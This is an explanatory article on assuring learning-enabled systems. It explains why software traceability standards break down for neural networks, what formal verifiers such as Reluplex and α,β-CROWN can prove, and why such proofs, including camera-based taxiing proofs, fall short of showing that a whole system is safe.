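# Assuring learning-enabled systems: the limits of formal verification and the role of testing

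## What is a learning-enabled system, and what does it mean to assure one?

A learning-enabled system is a vehicle, aircraft, robot or other machine whose behaviour is partly learned from data. Engineers write rules for most of the machine, but for at least one component they collect examples and use an algorithm to fit the component to those examples. Assurance is justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. The aviation, rail and car industries have spent decades working out how to get that confidence for machines that run on written rules, but some of their central methods do not carry over to learned components.

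### A car that brakes for pedestrians

In a car with automatic emergency braking, a camera sends images to a neural network, a program that turns pixel values into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. For each image, the network outputs a list of boxes marking objects, each with a label such as "pedestrian" and a score for how well the label fits. Conventional code then estimates how many seconds remain before the car reaches the object and applies the brakes if the number is too small. The network, unlike the braking code, is a learning-enabled component because its behaviour comes from data. The car is a learning-enabled system because it contains at least one such component.

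To build the network, people first draw a box around each object in a large set of images and label it. A training algorithm runs the images through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows with every missed person, wrong label or misplaced box. It then adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the loss, and repeats the process many times. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies report, points out that training rarely brings the loss to zero. Even zero loss on the training images would not guarantee correct results on new ones.

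Nobody can guarantee that a car will never hit anyone, so the committee defines safety as risk below a tolerable level, where risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. Assuring the car means giving good reasons to believe that its risk is below that level in its operational domain, which is the roads, weather, speeds and users its makers intend it for. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a US workshop series, add that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context and that nobody can settle it once and for all. An argument that a car is safe on dry motorways in daylight is no reason to believe it is safe in a snowy village at night. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a component and the data it receives in use.

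Assurance consists of verification and validation. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, the precise statement of what it must do. Validation means checking that the specification describes the right system for the purpose. Suppose a self-driving car's specification requires it to brake for any upright person in its lane. Engineers might verify that it always does so, but the car could still run over someone who has fallen. This would be a failure of validation, because the specification doesn't cover people who aren't upright.

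Engineers can verify a system by proof or by testing. In formal verification, they prove mathematically that a model of the system satisfies a precisely stated property. In test and evaluation, they run the system under chosen conditions and judge the results against its requirements.

### How engineers assure software that people wrote

The braking code poses no new problem. The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the US aviation standards body RTCA published in 2011. ISO 26262 has a similar role for road vehicles. Under DO-178C, developers grade their software from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where it would have no effect on safety. The grade determines how much evidence they must provide.

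The core of that evidence is a trace. For the car, it would begin with what the vehicle must do, such as stop before it reaches a person in its lane at any speed up to 50 km/h. From this the developers derive a software requirement to command full braking when an object labelled "pedestrian" is in the lane and the time to impact is under two seconds. They then write a line of code that checks those two conditions. They record every link, so a reviewer can start from a requirement and find the code that meets it, or start from a line of code and find out why it is there. The reviewer can also find requirements that have no code, and code that could cause unintended behaviour because no requirement calls for it.

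The developers also derive their tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. For the braking line, one test is enough, in which a pedestrian is ahead, the time to impact is short, and the car brakes. At Level B, the tests must also make each decision come out both true and false, so the developers add a case in which the car does not brake. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in the decision can change the outcome by itself. That takes three tests: a pedestrian with little time left, a pedestrian with plenty of time left, and a non-pedestrian object with little time left. If the tests leave any code unexecuted, the developers must explain whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

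The industries that work in this way have a strong safety record. The National Academies committee cites a fatality risk in commercial jet aviation of 0.11 per million flights in 2022. At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers share the credit with software standards, but the figure still shows the level of confidence that a new kind of component has to meet.

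### Where the trace breaks

The trace for the pedestrian network also starts with the requirement that the car must stop for people. The next step would be a software requirement that defines a pedestrian in terms of the network's input, a grid of pixel values, but nobody knows how to write such a requirement. The National Academies committee similarly notes that it is not clear how to specify that an image contains a car. Topcu and colleagues call the lack of actionable and unambiguous requirements a significant bottleneck for verification.

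The National Academies committee observes that each component in conventional design has a written functional specification, while a learned component's specification is its training examples. This specification is always incomplete, because no one can collect every possible camera image, let alone every combination of camera image and laser scan. Engineers have to assume that the network interpolates sensibly between the examples. The training set can also be wrong, as when an annotator forgets to draw a box around a person and that part of the image is treated as containing no one.

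Training data can specify something that nobody intended. The committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Its developers meant the images to define "bear", but the images also fit a rule about snow, and the training algorithm had no information about which rule the developers wanted.

Tracing upwards from the code fails as well. The code that runs a neural network is general-purpose arithmetic, and much the same code would run a network that recognises traffic lights. No line corresponds to "pedestrian", so a reviewer who asks why a line is there will learn only that it multiplies matrices. The coverage measure also loses its meaning, because processing one photograph of an empty car park executes nearly every line. Developers could therefore report almost full coverage before the network had processed an image of a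 single person. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for US government test teams, explains that the behaviour of such a system may depend more on the training dataset than on the algorithms that use it.

A reviewer cannot currently trace the requirement to the weights. What the network has learned about pedestrians is spread across a very large number of weights, and the National Academies committee considers it impossible to inspect the internals of such a model for gaps and errors. Researchers are looking for ways to extract causal explanations from the weights, but no method yet supports a line-by-line review.

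Retraining makes the problem worse. When a programmer changes the two-second threshold in the braking code, the trace shows which requirements and tests the change affects, and the rest of the evidence remains valid. But if the developers find that the network performs poorly at night, add ten thousand night images and retrain it, the algorithm may alter every weight. Detection at night will probably improve, but detection of wheelchair users at noon may also get better or worse, and the record would not show whether it had. The National Academies committee warns that small changes to training data or model parameters can have very large effects on a system's behaviour. Some of the old test results may still hold for the retrained network, but the developers have to test again to find out which.

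Much conventional practice still applies. Developers can trace and test the braking code, the camera driver and the programs that prepare the training data. They can also check the training program, for instance to confirm that it connects the network's layers properly. These checks are worth doing, but they don't show whether the network will detect a woman behind an umbrella. If it misses her, no part of the car has malfunctioned, because the code ran as written. ISO 21448, a newer road-vehicle standard, covers hazards like this, which arise when a system works as intended but meets a situation beyond its abilities. The standard gives developers a way to handle these hazards, but it cannot supply the missing definition of a pedestrian.

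### The claim and who makes it

If tracing fails, mathematics is the obvious place to look for equal rigour, and much of the research community looked there. In *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, a survey for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, Haugh, Sparrow and Tate found that the academic work relevant to defence was concentrated in formal methods, the family of mathematical techniques that includes formal verification, and that it left gaps. However, three official US documents support the claim that mathematical proof alone cannot show a learning-enabled system to be safe and that engineers must combine proof with evidence from tests, though they do not all support the same part of it.

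The oldest is the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016). The board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, argued that making sure an autonomous system responds properly to every possible input "will exceed the capability of conventional testing". It proposed simulating thousands of cases, measuring performance statistically against the required standard, and then testing the real system to confirm that simulated and real behaviour match at the extremes. The board also argued that nobody can exhaustively test software that keeps learning in service, because its behaviour changes with experience, so testing has to continue throughout its life. This second argument is weaker for a pedestrian network whose developers freeze its weights between updates, although it applies again at each update.

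The board also suggested that research on qualifying machines might start from the way institutions qualify people, since people are learning systems too and others trust them. A driving examiner, for example, judges how a candidate drives without inspecting the candidate's brain. The analogy is imperfect, because the examiner can safely assume that a candidate who stops for a man in a grey coat will also stop for a man in a red one, but the same assumption has to be checked for a neural network.

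The board's case is about testing autonomous systems, which need not have any learned component. It therefore supports the second half of the claim, that tests in several settings are necessary, but the first half needs other evidence. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, another paper on US defence systems, Porter, Bieber and colleagues judged that broad studies of this kind, including the board's, had only partly addressed how the department would certify safety and performance.

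In its February 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense repeats the board's passage and explains why comprehensive traditional testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs are hard to predict, they react to small changes in input, they are complex and opaque, they have huge numbers of parameters, and they depend on their training data in complicated ways. The department then presents formal methods as techniques that "complement traditional physical testing". It starts from physical testing and adds proof, whereas the claim as usually stated starts from proof and adds tests, though both end up with the same mixture. The department grants that formal methods, where they apply, give more confidence in their conclusions than testing can. It has reservations about how far they apply, because the traditional approach requires specifying from the outset what the software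 should mean, and a trained network has no meaning to analyse until after training.

The National Academies committee concludes that the verification of learned components has to rely on testing, for two reasons. There is no precise definition of a car in an image, and existing proofs about neural networks cover only restricted kinds of change to the input and do not scale to large networks. This is a judgement about the state of the art at the end of 2024. The committee also calls for more research into proofs that scale, so it does not regard the limit as necessarily permanent.

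The National Academies committee compares the best image classifier it cites, a 2019 model that labels 97.0 per cent of a standard set of photographs correctly, with a common baseline for safety-critical systems, an error rate of one in a billion. The figures are only roughly comparable, because the first counts photographs and the second counts errors of a whole system. A car sees the same pedestrian in many successive images, and missing one need not mean a collision. But correcting for that would not close a gap of this size, and the committee seems right to conclude that existing machine-learning methods cannot close it alone, so engineers have to design the rest of the system, with extra sensors and fault detection, to be safer than its network. The question is then whether the complete car is safe, and most of the testing also takes place at that level.

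Tests of a learning-enabled system take place in four settings, or testing venues:

- In simulation, a computer generates the street, the pedestrian and the camera image, and the developers run the car's software inside that artificial world.
- On a hardware-in-the-loop rig, the car's real computers or sensors run while software simulates everything around them.
- In a controlled trial, the complete car drives on a track where testers set the conditions, for example by pulling a dummy across the lane, and can intervene.
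- In an operational trial, the complete car drives in real or realistic conditions of use, with the people for whom its makers intend it.

The engineers put the results from these venues, and whatever they have proved, into an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about the car's safety to the evidence and assumptions behind it.

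## What can formal verification prove about a neural network?

Some networks take inputs that engineers can describe exactly, such as a distance, two angles and two speeds. Engineers can state what such a network must do over a whole range of these inputs, and a program can try to prove that it always does so. They can't write an equivalent requirement for detecting pedestrians in images, because nobody can define a pedestrian in pixel values.

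### A question about every input in a range

A verification query consists of a set of inputs, a network and a condition that the output must meet for every input in the set. The program that answers the query, called a verifier, searches for a counterexample, which is an input in the set whose output breaks the condition. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the failure by running the network on that input. If it proves that no counterexample exists, the output meets the condition for every input in the set, including the infinitely many that nobody will test. Sometimes the verifier runs out of time before doing either.

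*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied such queries to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system takes the position, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and outputs a turning instruction, or advisory. Its developers first built it as a lookup table, which needed over two gigabytes of memory, a worrying amount for certified avionics hardware. They then trained 45 small networks that could replace the table and needed less than three megabytes. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues argued that no number of simulations could rule out faults between the tested points.

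Each network has five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- v, the aircraft's own speed in feet per second
- w, the intruder's speed in feet per second

Each network outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. It chooses which of the 45 networks to use based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

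One of the properties covers an intruder that is close, almost straight ahead and flying almost directly towards the aircraft. In that situation the network must not output clear of conflict. Writing s for an advisory's score, the property is:

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v ≥ 980, w ≥ 960 ⟹ s(clear) > min{s(weak left), s(weak right), s(strong left), s(strong right)}

Katz and colleagues proved this property for all 42 networks they tested, in about 11 minutes per network on average. A network that violated it would be plainly unfit for use. But two aircraft approaching each other at those speeds are less than a second apart, so the proof does not show whether the network called for a turn early enough to make one.

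The verifier ran 171 queries across ten properties. It proved 130, refuted 36 and ran out of time on five. Thirty-five of the refutations concerned a single property, which required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The networks violated it because they are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. That behaviour turned out to be acceptable, so in those cases the property seems to have been wrong and the networks needed no repair. The last refutation exposed a fault in a network. When the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network should output either "weak left" again or "clear of conflict", but the verifier found an input for which it output neither. Simulations had already shown the same disagreement with the lookup table, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

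A verifier can check that a network gives the same answer throughout a region of inputs, even if nobody can say what the right answer is. A network is δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every input x′ whose values each differ from those of x by at most δ (‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ). Katz and colleagues checked this at five inputs of one ACAS Xu network. At one of them, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1. At another, the verifier proved robustness for δ = 0.025 but found a counterexample for δ = 0.05. They also tried to prove robustness at all inputs at once, which requires encoding two copies of the network, but succeeded only on small networks.

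### A proof small enough to do by hand

The ACAS Xu networks use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results, and applies ReLU to the total. Without ReLU, the network would be a single linear function, which would be easy to verify but could learn very little.

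Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the property to prove is y ≤ 1.5. The simplest method is to work out the lowest and highest possible values at each step. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same reasoning puts h₂ between 0 and 1. Adding the two ranges gives 0 ≤ y ≤ 2. This bound is true but too loose to prove the property, because it allows h₁ and h₂ to both be 1. That can never happen, since x₁ and x₂ would each have to exceed the other by 1.

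The remedy is to split the problem by the sign of x₁ − x₂. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = 0, so y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = x₂ − x₁, so y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1, which is a tighter bound than the property requires. If the property had been y ≤ 0.9, the same split would have led to a counterexample, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

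### Why the number of cases explodes

In each of those two cases, every neuron was either active, passing its value on, or inactive, giving zero. For any fixed combination of active and inactive neurons, the network is a linear formula, and standard software can quickly find its highest value. But a network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations. Ten copies of the little network side by side, each with its own pair of inputs, need 1,024 cases if the verifier splits on every sign. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, which gives up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, although many of them are impossible.

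Katz and colleagues showed that no method is likely to avoid the explosion altogether. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input and output that satisfy a given set of linear constraints. One can easily check a proposed answer by running the network, but finding one is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a classic problem in logic. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false makes every clause in a list true, where each clause has a form such as "A or B or not C".

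The proof turns any such list into a network. True is represented as 1, false as 0, and "not C" as 1 − C. For a clause with the three values a, b and c, the network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c)), which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. The network then adds up the results for all n clauses. The total can reach n only if some choice makes every clause true, so a verifier that decides whether the output can reach n also solves the logic problem. Real inputs can take values between 0 and 1, so Katz and colleagues add neurons that force each input close to one end. A fast method for verifying every network would therefore give a fast method for every problem in the class NP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

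Verifying a neural network can take less work in practice than in the worst case. Reluplex, a verifier built by Katz and colleagues, builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It lets a neuron's output temporarily differ from the value ReLU gives, then tries to repair the mismatch. It splits a neuron into its two cases only after five repairs to that neuron. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the state of all the others. Reluplex solved all eight simple ACAS Xu queries in a test with a four-hour limit, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three.

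### How current verifiers avoid most of the cases

Later tools mostly combine two techniques, bound propagation and branch and bound. The hand calculation above used a crude kind of bound propagation, which carried only a lowest and a highest number from one step to the next. Better tools carry linear formulas. If a neuron's input z lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2, which touches it at both ends of the range. Applied to the little network, this gives:

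h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2

h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2

When the verifier adds the two formulas, x₁ and x₂ cancel, leaving y ≤ 1. This proves the property without splitting, because the formulas preserve both neurons' dependence on the same difference.

Approximating each ReLU with a straight line loosens the bounds, and in a deep network the looseness builds up from layer to layer. When the final bound is too loose, the verifier uses branch and bound. It picks a neuron whose input could be positive or negative, splits the problem into one case where the neuron is active and one where it is inactive, and propagates bounds through each. If the new bound proves the property in one subproblem, the verifier can discard that subproblem and every case inside it, which may eliminate an enormous number of combinations. It keeps splitting the remaining subproblems until none are left, it finds a counterexample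 or time runs out. For a network with only a few inputs, a verifier can split the input ranges instead, for instance by treating distances above and below 1,650 feet separately.

According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the best tools seem to be converging on this combination, with graphics processors computing the bounds for many subproblems in parallel.

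### From one output to a moving vehicle

Everything so far concerns a single output. The ACAS Xu proofs cover which advisory the network gives in a situation, but they don't show that an aircraft following the advisories will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues left that to future work. To prove that, a verifier has to follow the aircraft through time, because each advisory changes the aircraft's course and therefore the network's next input. Engineers call this closed-loop verification, as opposed to the open-loop queries above. The annual ARCH-COMP competition has a category for it, which Sasaki and colleagues describe in the 2026 report as complementary to VNN-COMP, which poses open-loop queries.

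The main technique is reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the system could reach. Suppose a network controls the brakes of a car that is 40 to 41 metres from an obstacle and moving at 9 to 10 metres per second. The verifier propagates these ranges through the network and finds that the network always commands a deceleration of between 3 and 4 metres per second squared. It then uses the equations of motion to calculate that, after one second, the car is moving at between 5 and 7 metres per second and is between 31.5 and 34 metres from the obstacle. The verifier repeats the process with these new ranges. If the distance range stays above zero until the car must have stopped, the verifier has proved that the car does not hit the obstacle from any of the starting states.

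The range of distances grew from 1 metre to 2.5 metres in a single step. Some of this growth is real, but some may come from the method. The lower end of the new range is the distance for a car that started at the highest speed and braked the least. If the network brakes harder at higher speeds, that combination cannot occur. After many steps, the false growth can become so large that the computed range includes a collision that could never happen. Many tools therefore replace simple ranges with zonotopes or star sets, which are geometric shapes that record how one quantity depends on another. These sets are still usually larger than the true one, so finding no collision in them proves that none can occur in the steps analysed, but finding a possible collision may only mean that the calculation needs to be tighter.

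Another approach is to find a set of safe states that the system never leaves. If every state in the set leads to a state in the set after one step, proving this for one step proves safety for any length of time. One benchmark at VNN-COMP 2025 used this idea for control tasks with two to six state variables. Each network combined the controller, the equations of motion and the safety condition, which turned a question about motion into an ordinary open-loop query. The winning tool solved all 12 of these queries, but the networks had only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

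### What verifiers can do in competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020, and its 2025 edition gives the most detailed picture of what they can handle. Its figures are no longer the latest, though. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the following edition, which again used standard formats and hardware. In 2025, eight teams submitted tools and one withdrew. The organisers ran the remaining seven tools on rented machines of equal cost. Each query had a time limit, and the limits for each benchmark, or set of related queries, added up to at most six hours.

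A tool scored 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for running out of time, and minus 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers scaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool got 100. Nobody knew the right answer to most queries in advance, so when two tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to supply a counterexample, which the organisers checked by running the network on it.

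The winner was α,β-CROWN, a tool from a team led at the University of Illinois, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. On the 16 benchmarks of the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 queries out of about 2,700, or 95 per cent. That average is flattering, because 1,080 of the queries came from one benchmark with very small networks. Its results varied widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Queries | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
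|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Vision transformer (images) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% |
| VGG-16 (images) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

Verifying the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster. In 2017, Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per network on one of the ten properties, counting only the networks on which it succeeded. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query, although they also ran on newer hardware.

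The percentages for the image benchmarks need careful interpretation because the designers of the transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks removed images that a basic method could already verify, leaving only the harder ones. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed those three benchmarks, and the participating teams voted on which benchmarks to include in the main track. The competition is a good guide to what is possible, but its queries are not a random sample of those an engineer would need to answer.

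### Size and difficulty

The largest network in the table was among those with every query solved, but more than a third of the queries remained unsolved for a transformer with roughly 1/2,000 as many parameters. The number of parameters is therefore a poor measure of what a proof achieves. The amount of input variation and the number of neurons that could take either sign matter at least as much.

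The VGG-16 queries range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 pixel values. If only one pixel can change, most neurons receive nearly the same values as before and stay either active or inactive, so the verifier can treat their states as fixed and split only on the few that remain. The proof is valid for a network with 138 million parameters, but it covers a tiny set of images, so it would be misleading to say that verification "scales to 138 million parameters." Such proofs do scale to large networks when the property is narrow enough, so the National Academies committee's view that they don't also needs qualifying.

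One benchmark uses indoor photographs to test whether verifiers can determine if a classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves slightly. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 queries, on networks with up to 7.4 million parameters. However, the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, a range that a camera on a moving robot would leave almost immediately.

Rewriting a network can also make a query harder, even if every input still produces the same output. A tool called ReluSplitter does this by increasing the number of neurons with an undecided sign. Its designers applied it to ACAS Xu and three other older benchmarks. On the resulting mixture of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN solved 78 per cent of the queries and PyRAT solved 35 per cent.

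The benchmark closest to the pedestrian detector uses a simplified version of YOLO, a family of object-detection networks. Its designers replaced most of the network with a much smaller one, trained it to resist small changes in the image, and reduced the images to 52 by 52 pixels. Each query tests whether at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence after any small change to the image. α,β-CROWN solved 61 of 72 queries, or 85 per cent. For a car, such a proof would mean that slight noise in one particular photograph could not make the detector miss a pedestrian it had detected. The proof would not cover a photograph of the same person from another angle. It would also depend on the original detection being correct, because the property does not define a pedestrian.

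Other properties are closer to real engineering requirements. The aerospace company Collins proposed queries about a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft component. Some check whether the estimate moves in the right direction as sensor readings change, and others check whether it falls within an expected range under given conditions. Six of the seven tools solved all 62 queries. As with ACAS Xu, the engineers could write these properties down because the inputs were physical measurements.

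### When the verifier is wrong

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but there is no equally simple way to check a verifier's report that a property holds. This mattered at VNN-COMP 2025, where Kaulen and colleagues scored the main track twice because rounding sometimes made the same counterexample give slightly different outputs on different hardware. Under the strict scoring, a counterexample had to break the property with no tolerance when the organisers ran it, while the other scoring allowed a tolerance of one in a million. The strict scoring counted 62 answers as wrong, and the tolerant scoring counted 495.

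SobolBox gave most of these wrong answers, 437 under the tolerant scoring. It samples inputs and estimates the output range from them. Its developer describes its reports that a property holds as unsound, so it is closer to a testing tool than a prover. Four of the other six tools also gave wrong answers under the tolerant scoring. Only α,β-CROWN and nnenum made no errors under either scoring.

One benchmark was designed to catch such mistakes. Its designers, again the α,β-CROWN team, had planted a counterexample in each of its 50 queries, where standard searches would struggle to find it. α,β-CROWN found all 50. NeuralSAT wrongly reported that the property held in 12 cases, and a tool called CORA did so in 18. All 30 false proofs earned points under the strict scoring but counted as errors under the tolerant scoring.

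On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, a tool called NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 queries and won under the strict scoring. But α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the queries, so at most 171 of the properties could be true. The tolerant scoring marked 19 of NNV's proofs as wrong and reduced its score to zero. NNV includes a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the discrepancy.

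Kaulen and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Until then, engineers who include a verifier's result in an assurance case also rely on the verifier's code, and they need evidence that it works.

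## Why does such a proof not show that the whole system is safe?

A proof from a bug-free verifier shows only that a property holds for one set of weights and one set of inputs. The car may still be unsafe for six reasons, and better tools could address only some of them. The property may not capture what it means to recognise a person, the inputs may not include fog or a new road layout, and the verified network may be much smaller than the one a car needs. The proof may also rest on wrong assumptions about the road and other drivers, leave out how the car's computer rounds numbers, or describe a network that developers have since retrained.

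### Robustness in place of recognition

Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixel values. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz (not the Katz of Reluplex), Corso and colleagues faced the same problem with an aircraft that steers by camera, because they would have had to define every image that looks like a runway. They explain that such obstacles have led researchers to concentrate on robustness to small changes in the image.

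A network can be robust and still give wrong answers. One that answers "no pedestrian" to every image is perfectly robust, because no change to any image alters its answer. A person still has to check each photograph to confirm that the original answer was right.

When engineers cannot define correctness for a car's object-detection network, the best option is to state the safety requirement for the whole car. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that this is sometimes possible. For example, "the car never touches a person" describes positions without mentioning pixels. But the network still gets its input from the camera, so a proof of this statement needs a mathematical description of what the camera produces in every situation.

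### Fog and new roads

Robustness proofs usually cover tiny changes. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, for example, let each colour value in a photograph change by at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. Fog changes the values far more. A simple formula for fog blends every pixel with the grey of the fog:

new value = t × old value + (1 − t) × fog value

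Here t is the share of the light that gets through. If half of it does, fog with a value of 200 changes a dark coat's value from 40 to 120, which is forty times the limit on changes. Raising the limit to 80 would not help, because the set would then include images in which the coat can't be told apart from the wall behind it, and no network should have to give the same answer for all of them.

The formula allows a better query, in which the verifier lets t vary between 0.5 and 1 and checks every image in that range. The range has one dimension instead of one for each pixel. The proof then covers only fog that obeys the formula, but real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, glows in headlights and leaves drops on the lens. Engineers would have to model each of these effects and compare the model with photographs of fog.

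A new road layout is even harder to model, because no simple formula turns a photograph of a crossroads into a photograph of the roundabout that replaced it. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to model the wide range of real images a system might encounter.

### An aircraft that taxis by camera

Some researchers have tried to build such a model for taxiing aircraft. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its neural network, TaxiNet, uses an image from a camera on the aircraft to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and its heading error in degrees. A separate controller uses the two estimates to steer.

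Katz and colleagues studied the same task, apparently with a different network. Boeing's network has 24 layers and processes a picture of the taxiway, while theirs takes an image of only 8 by 16 grey pixels. In their example, a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan with a camera on its right wing taxis down a runway at 5 metres per second. The network estimates the aircraft's sideways position p and heading error θ, and the aircraft steers back towards the centre by setting its steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. Katz and colleagues wanted to prove that the aircraft never leaves the runway and that it moves towards the centre.

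They replaced the camera with a second neural network, the generator. They collected 10,000 pictures in a flight simulator, at positions up to 11 metres either side of the centre and headings up to 30 degrees either way, and shrank them to 8 by 16 pixels. They then trained the generator to produce such an image from four numbers: the position, the heading and two latent variables, which account for remaining differences, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. They trained it using a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which another network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones while the generator learns to produce images that the other network cannot distinguish from real ones. Connecting the generator to the original network produced a single network with four inputs instead of 128.

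The proof that the aircraft stays on the runway had four steps:

1. Divide the range of positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, use a verifier to find the lowest and highest steering angles that any state in the cell, with any values of the latent variables, could produce.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could reach at the next time step.
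4. Mark the cells off the runway, then mark every cell from which the aircraft might reach a marked one, and repeat until there are no more to mark.

An aircraft that starts in any unmarked cell provably stays on the runway. The unmarked cells include every sideways position on the runway, as long as the heading error is reasonably small. In the marked cells on the runway, the aircraft is near the edge and pointing outwards, so it probably has no room to turn. Katz and colleagues also followed an aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error under 10 degrees. After 16 seconds, all the states it could reach were near the centre, and it stayed there from then on.

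This guarantee covers the images that the generator can produce from those positions and headings with both latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8. Katz and colleagues had trained the generator with values from −1 to 1, but narrowed the range because it often produced flawed images near the ends. The training images all came from the simulator and showed one 200-metre stretch of one runway. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. The proof therefore gives no assurance about rain, dusk, a parked truck or the same runway photographed by a real camera.

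The proof may not even cover most of the training pictures, because the generator is unlikely to reproduce any of them exactly. Katz and colleagues found the closest image the generator could make to each training picture. In the worst match, the edge line of the runway was at a slightly different angle. Even a difference that small puts a picture outside the proof, unless the proof allows for it. They suggest adding small pixel changes to the generated images in future proofs, so that robustness covers the small differences between pictures while the generator accounts for the large ones.

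*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses a different approach for Boeing's TaxiNet. It starts from the worst case, in which the network's estimates can be arbitrarily wrong, and looks for assumptions about the network that would keep the aircraft safe. This does not require a generator, but someone still has to use real pictures to check whether the network satisfies the assumptions.

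### From 128 pixels to a street

The scope of such proofs has grown slowly. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) added an emergency braking task and included a network that takes 32-by-32-pixel colour images. It also analysed several control steps together, which loses less precision than analysing them one at a time. In one taxiing case with coarser cells, analysing two steps together proved safety where the older method and a one-step version both failed.

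Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, went further on the braking task. With greyscale images, the best previous verifier had left 38 per cent of the states undecided. Akinwande and colleagues resolved all of them, either proving a cell safe or finding a failure in it. With colour images, for which nobody had reported results before, they resolved over 80 per cent.

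The generator used for the colour images is a new kind whose latent variables are physical quantities, such as the lighting. This makes the guarantee easier to interpret, because engineers can measure whether the light at a junction falls within a stated range, whereas nobody can say what a latent variable between −0.8 and 0.8 means on an airfield. The new generator is also much smaller than the GANs and reproduced unseen images more faithfully, although its training images still came from a simulation.

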